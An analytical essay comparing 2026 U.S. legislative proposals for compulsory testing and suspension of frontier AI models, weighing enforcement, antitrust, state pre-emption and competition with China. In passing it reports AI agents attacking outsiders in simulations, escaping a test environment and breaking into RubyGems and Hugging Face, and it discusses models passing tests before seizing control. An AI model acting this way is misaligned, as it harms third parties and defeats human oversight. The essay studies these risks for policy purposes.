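China's regulators can block the release of an untested chatbot, but no American official has a general power to block the release of an untested frontier model. In 2026, members of Congress and two of the leading AI companies proposed several ways to change this. They disagreed most about who should be able to stop a dangerous model and what evidence that should require.

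U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, started in June with a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered jobs, fraud and free speech. In July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

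OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework the same month, and by October it was showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework. In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's principles |
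|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before public release of the most capable models | At least every six months, at the largest companies | Periodically | Before release, with risk assessments for training and internal use too |
| Who tests | CAISI | A licensed evaluator that the company hires | A registered evaluator that the company may pay | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Time limit | The company may release if CAISI misses its deadline | Evaluator reports imminent danger within 72 hours | Evaluator reports imminent danger within 72 hours | 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next |
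| Who can stop a model | Nobody | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, if abilities outrun safeguards |
| Internal use | Periodic outside assessment | Same duties as for release | Covered | Covered |
| State laws on the same risks | Replaced | Replaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Some replaced | Kept, and states may go further |

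### A review with a deadline

Under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, companies would have to submit their most capable models before releasing them. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and then recommend changes. The company, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model. It would also publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by Congress for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

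In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) went through the blueprint line by line. She argued that a mandatory review without the power to block a release is closer to an advisory one, and that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo a catastrophe.

The review would still change a company's incentives, because its American rivals would face the same wait. Companies would also have to disclose CAISI's findings, which would make a bad result much harder to hide. A company that expected to lose customers over such a result would have a reason to fix the model before releasing it. The blueprint would do least about a danger to people who aren't customers, since the company could disclose the danger and launch anyway.

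The deadline could also let companies release models before CAISI has finished testing them. Judging by its published total, CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month. If Congress gave it 30 days and companies submitted five models in one month, CAISI would finish two at that pace, and companies could release the other three without a result. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That would help with a temporary queue, but if five models arrived every month, the backlog would keep growing.

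Companies could also use up the testing period by handing over a working version late or answering questions slowly. Congress could prevent this by starting the period only when testers have everything they need. It would also have to avoid rushed approvals like those researchers found at the FDA just before its deadlines.

More money would help only if CAISI could hire the right people. Khan estimated that the Obernolte–Trahan draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. She expected experts to be harder to get than computing power, because AI companies pay them much more. She also questioned OpenAI's plan for a network of private assessors alongside CAISI. With only about five frontier companies to examine, the government might set up its own assessments faster, and its assessors would not depend on the companies for fees.

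### An evaluator and a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would rely on private evaluators and a court, according to Politico's reporting, summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine an AI company and its models. The company could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, which no other part of the government could do.

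The danger would have to be serious enough to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A judge doesn't answer to the White House, so this arrangement would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But the government would have to persuade the judge before it could act against the model. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have clear evidence of an emergency, but they would find it much harder to decide between experts who disagreed about what a test's results meant.

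They would often disagree, because the danger must be imminent. A test can show that a model could cause terrible harm, but it rarely shows that anybody is about to use it that way. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 29% of simulated runs, but even that would hardly prove an imminent loss of $1 billion. Unlike an unproven drug, which stays off the market, a model would stay in use if the evidence was unclear.

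In June, Anthropic had asked for more than the October draft includes. Its framework called for outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also have let a government agency block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft reportedly omits automated research from the grounds for a suspension and gives the decision to a court. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

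### An emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would impose more duties on larger companies. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report with the results of its risk assessments, among other things, by the time the model launches. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit of whether they followed it. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework was good enough.

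Under this last duty, the evaluator would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes beyond the audits in Illinois, which check whether a company follows its own rules. A private firm would find this extremely difficult to judge for a general-purpose model, and the bill lets the evaluator propose its methods in a plan that the government must approve.

The evaluator would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not hold back bad news. The company would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The company would publish a redacted copy of the report. The same duties would apply to models the company used only internally.

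Evaluators would have some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct, and they would have to meet a high standard of proof. The company would also choose its evaluator, so it could look for a lenient one. Khan mentioned rotation and independent selection as standard remedies for the same problem in OpenAI's plan, and either would work here too.

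Six months is a long time between reports, given that OpenAI released two flagship models less than 11 weeks apart in the autumn of 2026. The bill partly deals with this by requiring an extra report within seven days if the evaluator concludes that new abilities have made its last approval invalid, but companies would not have to wait for the evaluator before launching a model.

If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to inform the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. This first order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last another 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Even without renewal,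 a model could be unavailable for 135 days, long enough for a company to lose a three-month lead.

Courts could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could therefore keep its model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge examined the reasons. The Secretary would have to inform Congress within three days, publish final orders and give reasons. These requirements would make abuse easier to expose, but they would not return the model to the market.

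Anthropic's draft protects better against such abuse, while the FRONTIER Act allows a faster response to a real emergency. Congress could combine them by letting the Secretary issue an order immediately but having it lapse after a week or two unless a judge confirmed it.

The bill would also make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the kind of informal control Londoño objected to after Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as espionage.

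### Does $1 million a day matter?

The usual fine in the FRONTIER Act is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that released a model without a required assessment and completed it 30 days later would owe at most $30 million for that violation. In the earlier example, the expected sanction has to reach $200 million before testing pays. The maximum fine would reach that level after 200 days if the company was certain to be caught, or after 400 days if it had a one in two chance of being caught. A company that broke several rules at once would owe more, and a court could order it to comply, but the fine alone would not outweigh the value of a lucrative early launch.

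Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days. Detection would be close to certain if the model was still on sale, so this penalty would exceed the $200 million in the example. People who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. A company would therefore have a much stronger reason to obey an order to stop than to do the testing that might show the order was needed.

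The bill doesn't list tests that every model must take before launch either. Companies would write their own frameworks, as they do in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days. The bill would make testing compulsory if those requirements included specific tests before each release, but it would add little to what California already requires if companies only had to describe their methods.

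The first assessments by licensed evaluators would also take a while to arrive. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, companies have a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator, and the evaluator has up to six months to report. Even if the first licence were issued on the day the rules were due, the first report might not appear until about two years after the bill became law. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect immediately.

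The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. That would keep small companies exempt, but the government couldn't extend the rules to a dangerous model trained cheaply.

The July bill is weaker than the June draft in some details. The Great American AI Act would have counted the failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident, which could have included the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5. The July bill dropped this but still counts a loss of control over a model, so companies would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face within 72 hours. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that same week as a reason for the bill.

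### Testing before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's principles would apply earlier than a rule that covers only a model's release. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out the compulsory tests, alongside embedded evaluators.

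Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model. Gupta reported that Amodei compared this wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. It would give testers time before the company could use the model for the research that would put it furthest ahead of its rivals. American rivals would all wait equally long, but Chinese companies could catch up. This is partly why Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres.

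His final principle would let officials block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. That makes this power much stronger than the one in Anthropic's October draft. But officials would need agreed measurements, and Khan pointed out that researchers have none yet for loss of control or for AI's ability to improve itself.

Mowshowitz supported most of the principles but doubted that the early ones would have much force. A company could satisfy the letter of the law with a risk report that was hard to fault but not very informative. He noted that Anthropic had written a framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own safety policy. Giving the outside testers the power to delay a launch would address part of his concern.

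Amodei also wants companies that follow the new rules to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Companies would then still bear their share of accident losses, which the earlier version of California's SB 813 would have reduced.

### Can rivals agree on their own rules?

The common standards that OpenAI's leaders called for in November could conflict with antitrust law. The law usually allows competitors to agree on how to test a product, but they take a much greater legal risk if they agree on when to sell it.

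The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, but they almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to raise prices or limit output. A promise by five AI companies to release nothing before March could look like a limit on output.

Public safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers had argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies that jointly delayed releasing their models would have to make a similar argument.

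Courts also have reason to be suspicious of standards written by an industry. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the association that writes the American electrical code and voted to keep plastic pipes out of the code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. A few large AI companies could write a testing standard that is too expensive for smaller rivals to meet.

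A company that loses a private antitrust case has to pay three times the damage it caused. A 2004 law reduces this to the actual damage for standards bodies that notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could therefore get this protection, but its members would not.

Congress could write a clearer antitrust exemption, and a separate House bill, H.R. 9914, addresses the issue. An exemption for shared tests and a minimum testing period would help most if it also let companies penalise members that broke the rules. The chemical industry's association hardly penalised its members. The exemption should not cover prices, customers or wages, and a government agency should approve the rules, since companies would otherwise be tempted to set a waiting period that suited the market leader.

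A testing requirement largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies don't make an agreement with each other by obeying a law. They may also lobby for a law together, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a delay, even though they might not be allowed to agree on one themselves.

### What would happen to state laws?

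A federal law can replace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. OpenAI's blueprint would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also want one national standard instead of 50 different ones. For now, though, the three state laws are similar enough that large companies can comply with all of them fairly easily.

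The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. It is unclear whether "new" means obligations that states adopt later or any that go beyond the federal ones. Since the bill also says states may not "enforce" such obligations, companies would probably argue that much of California's SB 53 no longer applied.

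Pre-emption could leave a gap before the federal rules apply. The bill sets no later date for it, so pre-emption would start when the bill became law, but large companies would have a year before they needed a federal safety framework or audit. California's requirement to publish a framework and follow it is already in force. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, where the new federal system might take years to build. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule until its federal replacement started.

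State attorneys general could ask to receive companies' reports and sue for the federal penalties, so a violation might still lead to a lawsuit even if the federal administration chose to ignore it. But states could not require anything stronger, such as an audit before each release.

Anthropic's position on pre-emption has been less consistent. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" pre-emption limited to the safety functions that a federal law covers. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, including California's. Six weeks later, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. These positions are compatible only if the federal law replaces very little state law.

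### What lapses in January

The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9914 will lapse if they have not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft. Anthropic was still pitching its bill to lawmakers in October, and OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's principles are not written as bills.

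Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Their committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings and votes. They can also demand documents and testimony from AI companies without the president's agreement, so Congress could learn more about skipped or hurried tests even if it passes no law.

Passing a bill will be harder, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. InfoCom reported that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes to pass almost any law.

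The FRONTIER Act is a likely starting point because it already has sponsors from both parties. One of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyan, called it "not perfect" and only a first step. If his party had a majority, it could try to add compulsory tests before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further by proposing a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Even a ban would require some testing, because officials would have to determine whether a model was too powerful for people to control.

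## What are the strongest arguments for and against compulsory testing?

The first argument for compulsory testing is that people outside the company would bear most of the losses from a serious AI accident. In the earlier example, the company bears a tenth of the loss, so it profits from a launch that society should not want. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, links this problem to company law, which limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. The article argues that this limit is fair only if insurance or a compensation fund can pay the people a company harms. They can cover a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies describe to their own investors. The article also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about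 80% of which it cannot cancel. Anthropic therefore owes more than $400 billion whether or not its newest model is on sale, which makes it harder to delay a release.

However, Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so it has far more to lose than the $10 billion in the example. The risk of such a loss gives the richest companies good reason to guard against moderate accidents. This incentive is weak for a start-up with few assets, or for a disaster that would cost more than any company is worth.

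A single rule would also stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones, because no company could gain an advantage by skipping tests. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described a race in which "even developers genuinely worried about the technology fear slowing down". But the rule treats rivals equally only if their reviews take equally long. If officials review one company's model in 20 days and another's in 50, the first company gets a 30-day head start. Giving every company the same fixed waiting period would be fairer than letting each review end whenever the testers finish.

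### Tests that outsiders cannot check

In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Ramos argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to assess its risks. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, cites Meta as a precedent in *Slippery slop*. The company set up bodies to govern itself from about 2018, and almost a decade later jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

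The companies can answer that they already test. Mowshowitz agrees that the major ones do, and writes that not doing so would be insane, but he questions whether anything happens when a test goes badly. Ramos asks who selects the embedded evaluators. A legal duty to test would not resolve either concern by itself, because a company that picks and pays its evaluator has the same influence over the result whether or not the law required it to hire one. These concerns are a reason for compulsory testing only if the law also takes the choice of evaluator away from the company or sends the results to someone else.

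Supporters also worry that companies can drop out of voluntary testing. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, which Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* calls a first for a major model. Anthropic may have tested the model well itself, and nobody has shown that it was dangerous. But Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its rivals, and it had signed an agreement with the British government. If it can skip an outside test without a penalty, a less careful company can too.

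When a single model can harm everybody, a fairly reliable promise to test from each company can still leave the public badly protected. Suppose, using invented figures, that five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping such a promise, independently of each other. The chance that all five keep it is only 59%. A law couldn't guarantee compliance, but if it raised each company's chance to 99%, the chance that all five tested would be 95%.

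### The danger of an official pass

Some critics of compulsory testing want stricter control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future. Approving models one by one could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", they write, as quoted by Common Dreams. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) points to a Washington state law on facial recognition, passed with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits instead of the ban on police use that many campaigners had wanted.

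The harm from a misleading pass depends on how people react to it. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If people treat approved models as they would have treated untested ones, the test halves the expected harm. If approval makes customers and officials relax so much that the risk from each approved model doubles, the test has no net benefit, and if they relax further, it increases the expected harm.

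Voluntary tests can mislead people too, and fewer outsiders usually examine them. The risk of misleading people is therefore a weak argument for keeping tests voluntary, but a much stronger one against vague safety certificates. Regulators could publish what the testers did not examine, and courts could refuse to treat a pass as proof that the company took reasonable care. Even so, people are likely to trust an official approval more than a company's own claim, so a poor official test could mislead more of them.

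### The moat

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. He said in September that they are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, and he has also called such barriers a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint.

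A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company than on a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.05% of a $40 billion turnover but 20% of a $100 million turnover, and the smaller company might give up.

Thresholds can remove most of this burden. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, The Decoder reported. In the example, a company just above the revenue threshold would still spend 4% of its revenue, 80 times the share the largest company would spend. Public money could pay for the tests, but it couldn't make up for the lost time. An established company can sell its older models during a review, while a start-up waiting to launch its only product earns nothing. Exempting small developers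 is also risky, because a cheaply trained model can still be dangerous.

Ferguson mainly objected to companies asking for regulation together with an antitrust exemption, which a testing law doesn't need. He also described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling. He saw a greater risk of monopoly in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A company that can pay for the chips to train a frontier model can probably pay for a test. The objection that regulation protects established companies from competition is more serious for detailed rules that those companies help to write, and for long queues for testing.

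### Thirty days and the lead over China

President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. On this view, delaying a model's release makes people wait longer for better medicine and cheaper software, and gives China time to catch up.

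A regular 30-day test would leave customers using models about a month older than they otherwise would. That is a real loss, although the people who would have benefited are hard to identify, as with delayed drugs. The loss would be greater if testers held back a harmless model. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) cites OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that now look exaggerated. But OpenAI made that decision on its own judgement, and a published threshold would at least have let it show that the model was harmless and release it. Polls suggest that the public would accept some delay. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, though this is easier to say before giving anything up.

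The argument about China can be checked against measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

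| Measure of the gap | Months | Share lost to a 30-day test | Share lost to a 90-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, average in 2026 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 | 14% | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 | 14–17% | 43–50% |
| Possible gap if the restrictions work | 9 | 11% | 33% |

A 30-day test would leave most of the American lead in place on all of these estimates. A review that overran to 90 days would use up much more of it and nearly close the smallest gap recorded since 2023.

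Whether testing delays accumulate matters more than how long each one lasts. If companies keep building the next model during a 30-day test, a seven-month lead over Chinese developers in release dates shrinks to six months and stays there, however many models they test. But if a company needs four months to build each model and can't start the next one until the test is over, a 30-day test stretches each cycle to five months and cuts the pace of progress by a fifth. If Chinese developers kept up the original pace, a seven-month lead would then last a little under three years, or about 16 months with a 90-day test.

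Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls between these cases, because a company's staff and older models could keep working on the next model. The Greek business publication Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026) reported that regulators could also extend the wait, so the burden it imposed would depend on how often they did.

The lead also depends partly on American releases. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, mainly by training on the models' answers, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). If the agencies are right, delaying an American launch also delays Chinese developers' access to the material they copy. Several leading Chinese companies deny that copying explains their progress.

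Stanford's AI Index suggests a closer race, with a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, and the leading models have changed since then. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and China's best model had 47. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

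Something like the feared delay happened in June. While the Trump administration was debating how to let Anthropic release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a Chinese company published GLM-5.2, which matched the older Claude Opus 4.8 at working independently, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Customers who had lost Anthropic's best models could turn to a strong, free Chinese one. The United States kept its lead, but a long suspension might have made some of those customers leave for good.

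Competition is tighter among American companies. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led its index for much more than three months. A testing law therefore has to cover all of these companies at once.

Amodei accepts that China limits how far democracies can slow down. But when the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that fear of China therefore discourages regulation however large the US lead is. Qian also doubts that China could turn a short American delay into a lasting lead, since its abundant electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Tom's Hardware reports a listed speed of 2 petaflops at low precision for Huawei's upcoming chip, compared with 50 for Nvidia's newest. Competition with China is a strong objection to an open-ended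 delay, but a weak one to a 30-day test that doesn't hold up the next model.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of a closed model can fix or withdraw it if testers find a flaw, but nobody can recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. So even someone who thinks monitoring after release is enough for ChatGPT has a reason to want an open model tested before release, with its safeguards removed.

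Many of the strongest open models come from China, and an American law could hardly stop developers there from publishing them. It could forbid American cloud companies to host untested models, but people could still download them from foreign websites. If the law delayed only American open models, it might push users towards Chinese ones.

A high threshold would reduce that risk. Inkling 2 Mini, a recent open model from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on the index, level with a similar Chinese model and far below the leader's 65. A law aimed at the most dangerous capabilities could exempt such models, but it would cover an American open model near the frontier, where an irreversible mistake would do the most harm.

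Testing closed models would also give people early warning about open ones. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that dangerous abilities will eventually appear in open models that run on ordinary hardware. Open models lag closed ones by four months on average, so if a test in January shows that a closed model can break into bank networks, a downloadable model may be able to do so by about May. Banks could use those months to repair their systems, even though no American regulator could have stopped the open model.

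### Who would the testers answer to?

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a general-purpose technology poses too broad a range of risks for a single licensing body. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he prefers to let private organisations verify companies' safety claims. A law could partly address his objection by covering only a few extreme dangers and licensing private testers. But few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them know each other. Hot Air, a conservative site, complains that Anthropic and the groups likely to supply evaluators are linked by shared funders, friendships and even marriages, so Anthropic's associates would judge its rivals. Such connections are a good reason to publish financial ties and to keep former colleagues of a company's staff off its reviews, though they do not prove that a tester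 would distort a result. Government testers would be further from the industry, but the government struggles to match industry pay.

Government testers would worry Ball more, because they would bring officials closer to the decision. He calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over such a fundamental technology. His best evidence is a dispute he described to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon ended the contract and designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for companies such as China's Huawei. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

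The government did that without a testing law, just as it used export controls against Fable 5 in June. Rejecting a testing law would not remove those powers. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei wants any power to block to be subject to "a defined administrative process". A clear process would make a political decision easier to expose.

Some danger would remain, because a power to block every frontier model is larger than a power to drop one supplier. Officials could also abuse this power by failing to use it. They could reward a friendly company by accepting a weak test and leaving a dangerous model on sale, and no company would have a reason to appeal. Publishing the test results would help guard against both kinds of abuse.

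### Liability and incident reports

In *Be It Enacted* (Hyperdimensional, October 2025), Ball proposed relying on courts to compensate people for harm and requiring companies only to disclose how they manage risks, without regulating how they develop models. After Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, he still opposed licensing but wrote that a hands-off approach was unlikely to work either.

Liability's great advantage over testing is that nobody has to predict the harm. Suppose that in the earlier example the company had to pay for the whole $100 billion accident and could afford to. Skipping the tests would then gain it $300 million but add $1 billion to its expected costs. It would have a reason to test as long as victims won more than 30% of their cases. Lina Khan points out that product liability and negligence law already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such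 lawsuits proceed. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, of which Ferguson is a vice chair, is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts.

Liability fails where testing matters most, because even an insured company may be unable to pay for the largest losses, and victims may be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports that Representative Ro Khanna has also called for criminal penalties. The fear of prison can influence an executive whose company could never pay for the damage, but prosecutors would still have to prove fault after the fact. Khan recommends enforcing existing law now and also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, and Amodei wants both too, so neither treats liability as a substitute for testing.

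Reporting incidents after release costs less than testing, does not delay releases and can reveal failures that no tester thought of. OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, an online service for programmers, months before they attacked Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September. If OpenAI had noticed at the time and been required to report it within 15 days, as Anthropic's framework would require, officials and other companies might have had a warning before July. A reporting law may also be easier to pass. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and by Wiblin's count Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. He sees signs, though not clear ones, that incident reporting could attract enough Republicans. But a report can help prevent only later accidents, so it is a poor substitute for a test where the first accident could be catastrophic or where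 the model is already on thousands of private computers.

### A ban

Some critics consider testing too weak a response. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

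The bill's supporters include employees of the leading companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The supporters' best argument is that some mistakes could never be corrected. A system capable of taking control from people might pass 99 tests and then take control in the hundredth situation. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, said that even Amodei's waiting periods would let companies get "dangerously close to the line", as Common Dreams reported.

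A ban also needs a threshold, and the bill's definition of superintelligence is hard to apply. Stanford's index already reports models that beat human baselines in science and coding but do badly at many practical tasks. Officials would have to decide how many tasks count as a broad range, and they would need tests to tell whether a model qualifies or whether someone could easily modify a weaker one to qualify. The bill would also require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system that fell short of superintelligence, so its supporters are asking for compulsory testing as well as a ban.

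The argument about China is much stronger against a pause than against a 30-day test. A pause that lasted until Congress had created an agency and the agency had written its rules could easily outlast a seven-month lead. Sanders and Casar propose to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would not depend on China's agreement. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. People who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone can answer that it doesn't matter which country builds it first. Those who think that careful testing can make the danger small have much more to lose from a pause, and no existing test can show which group is right.
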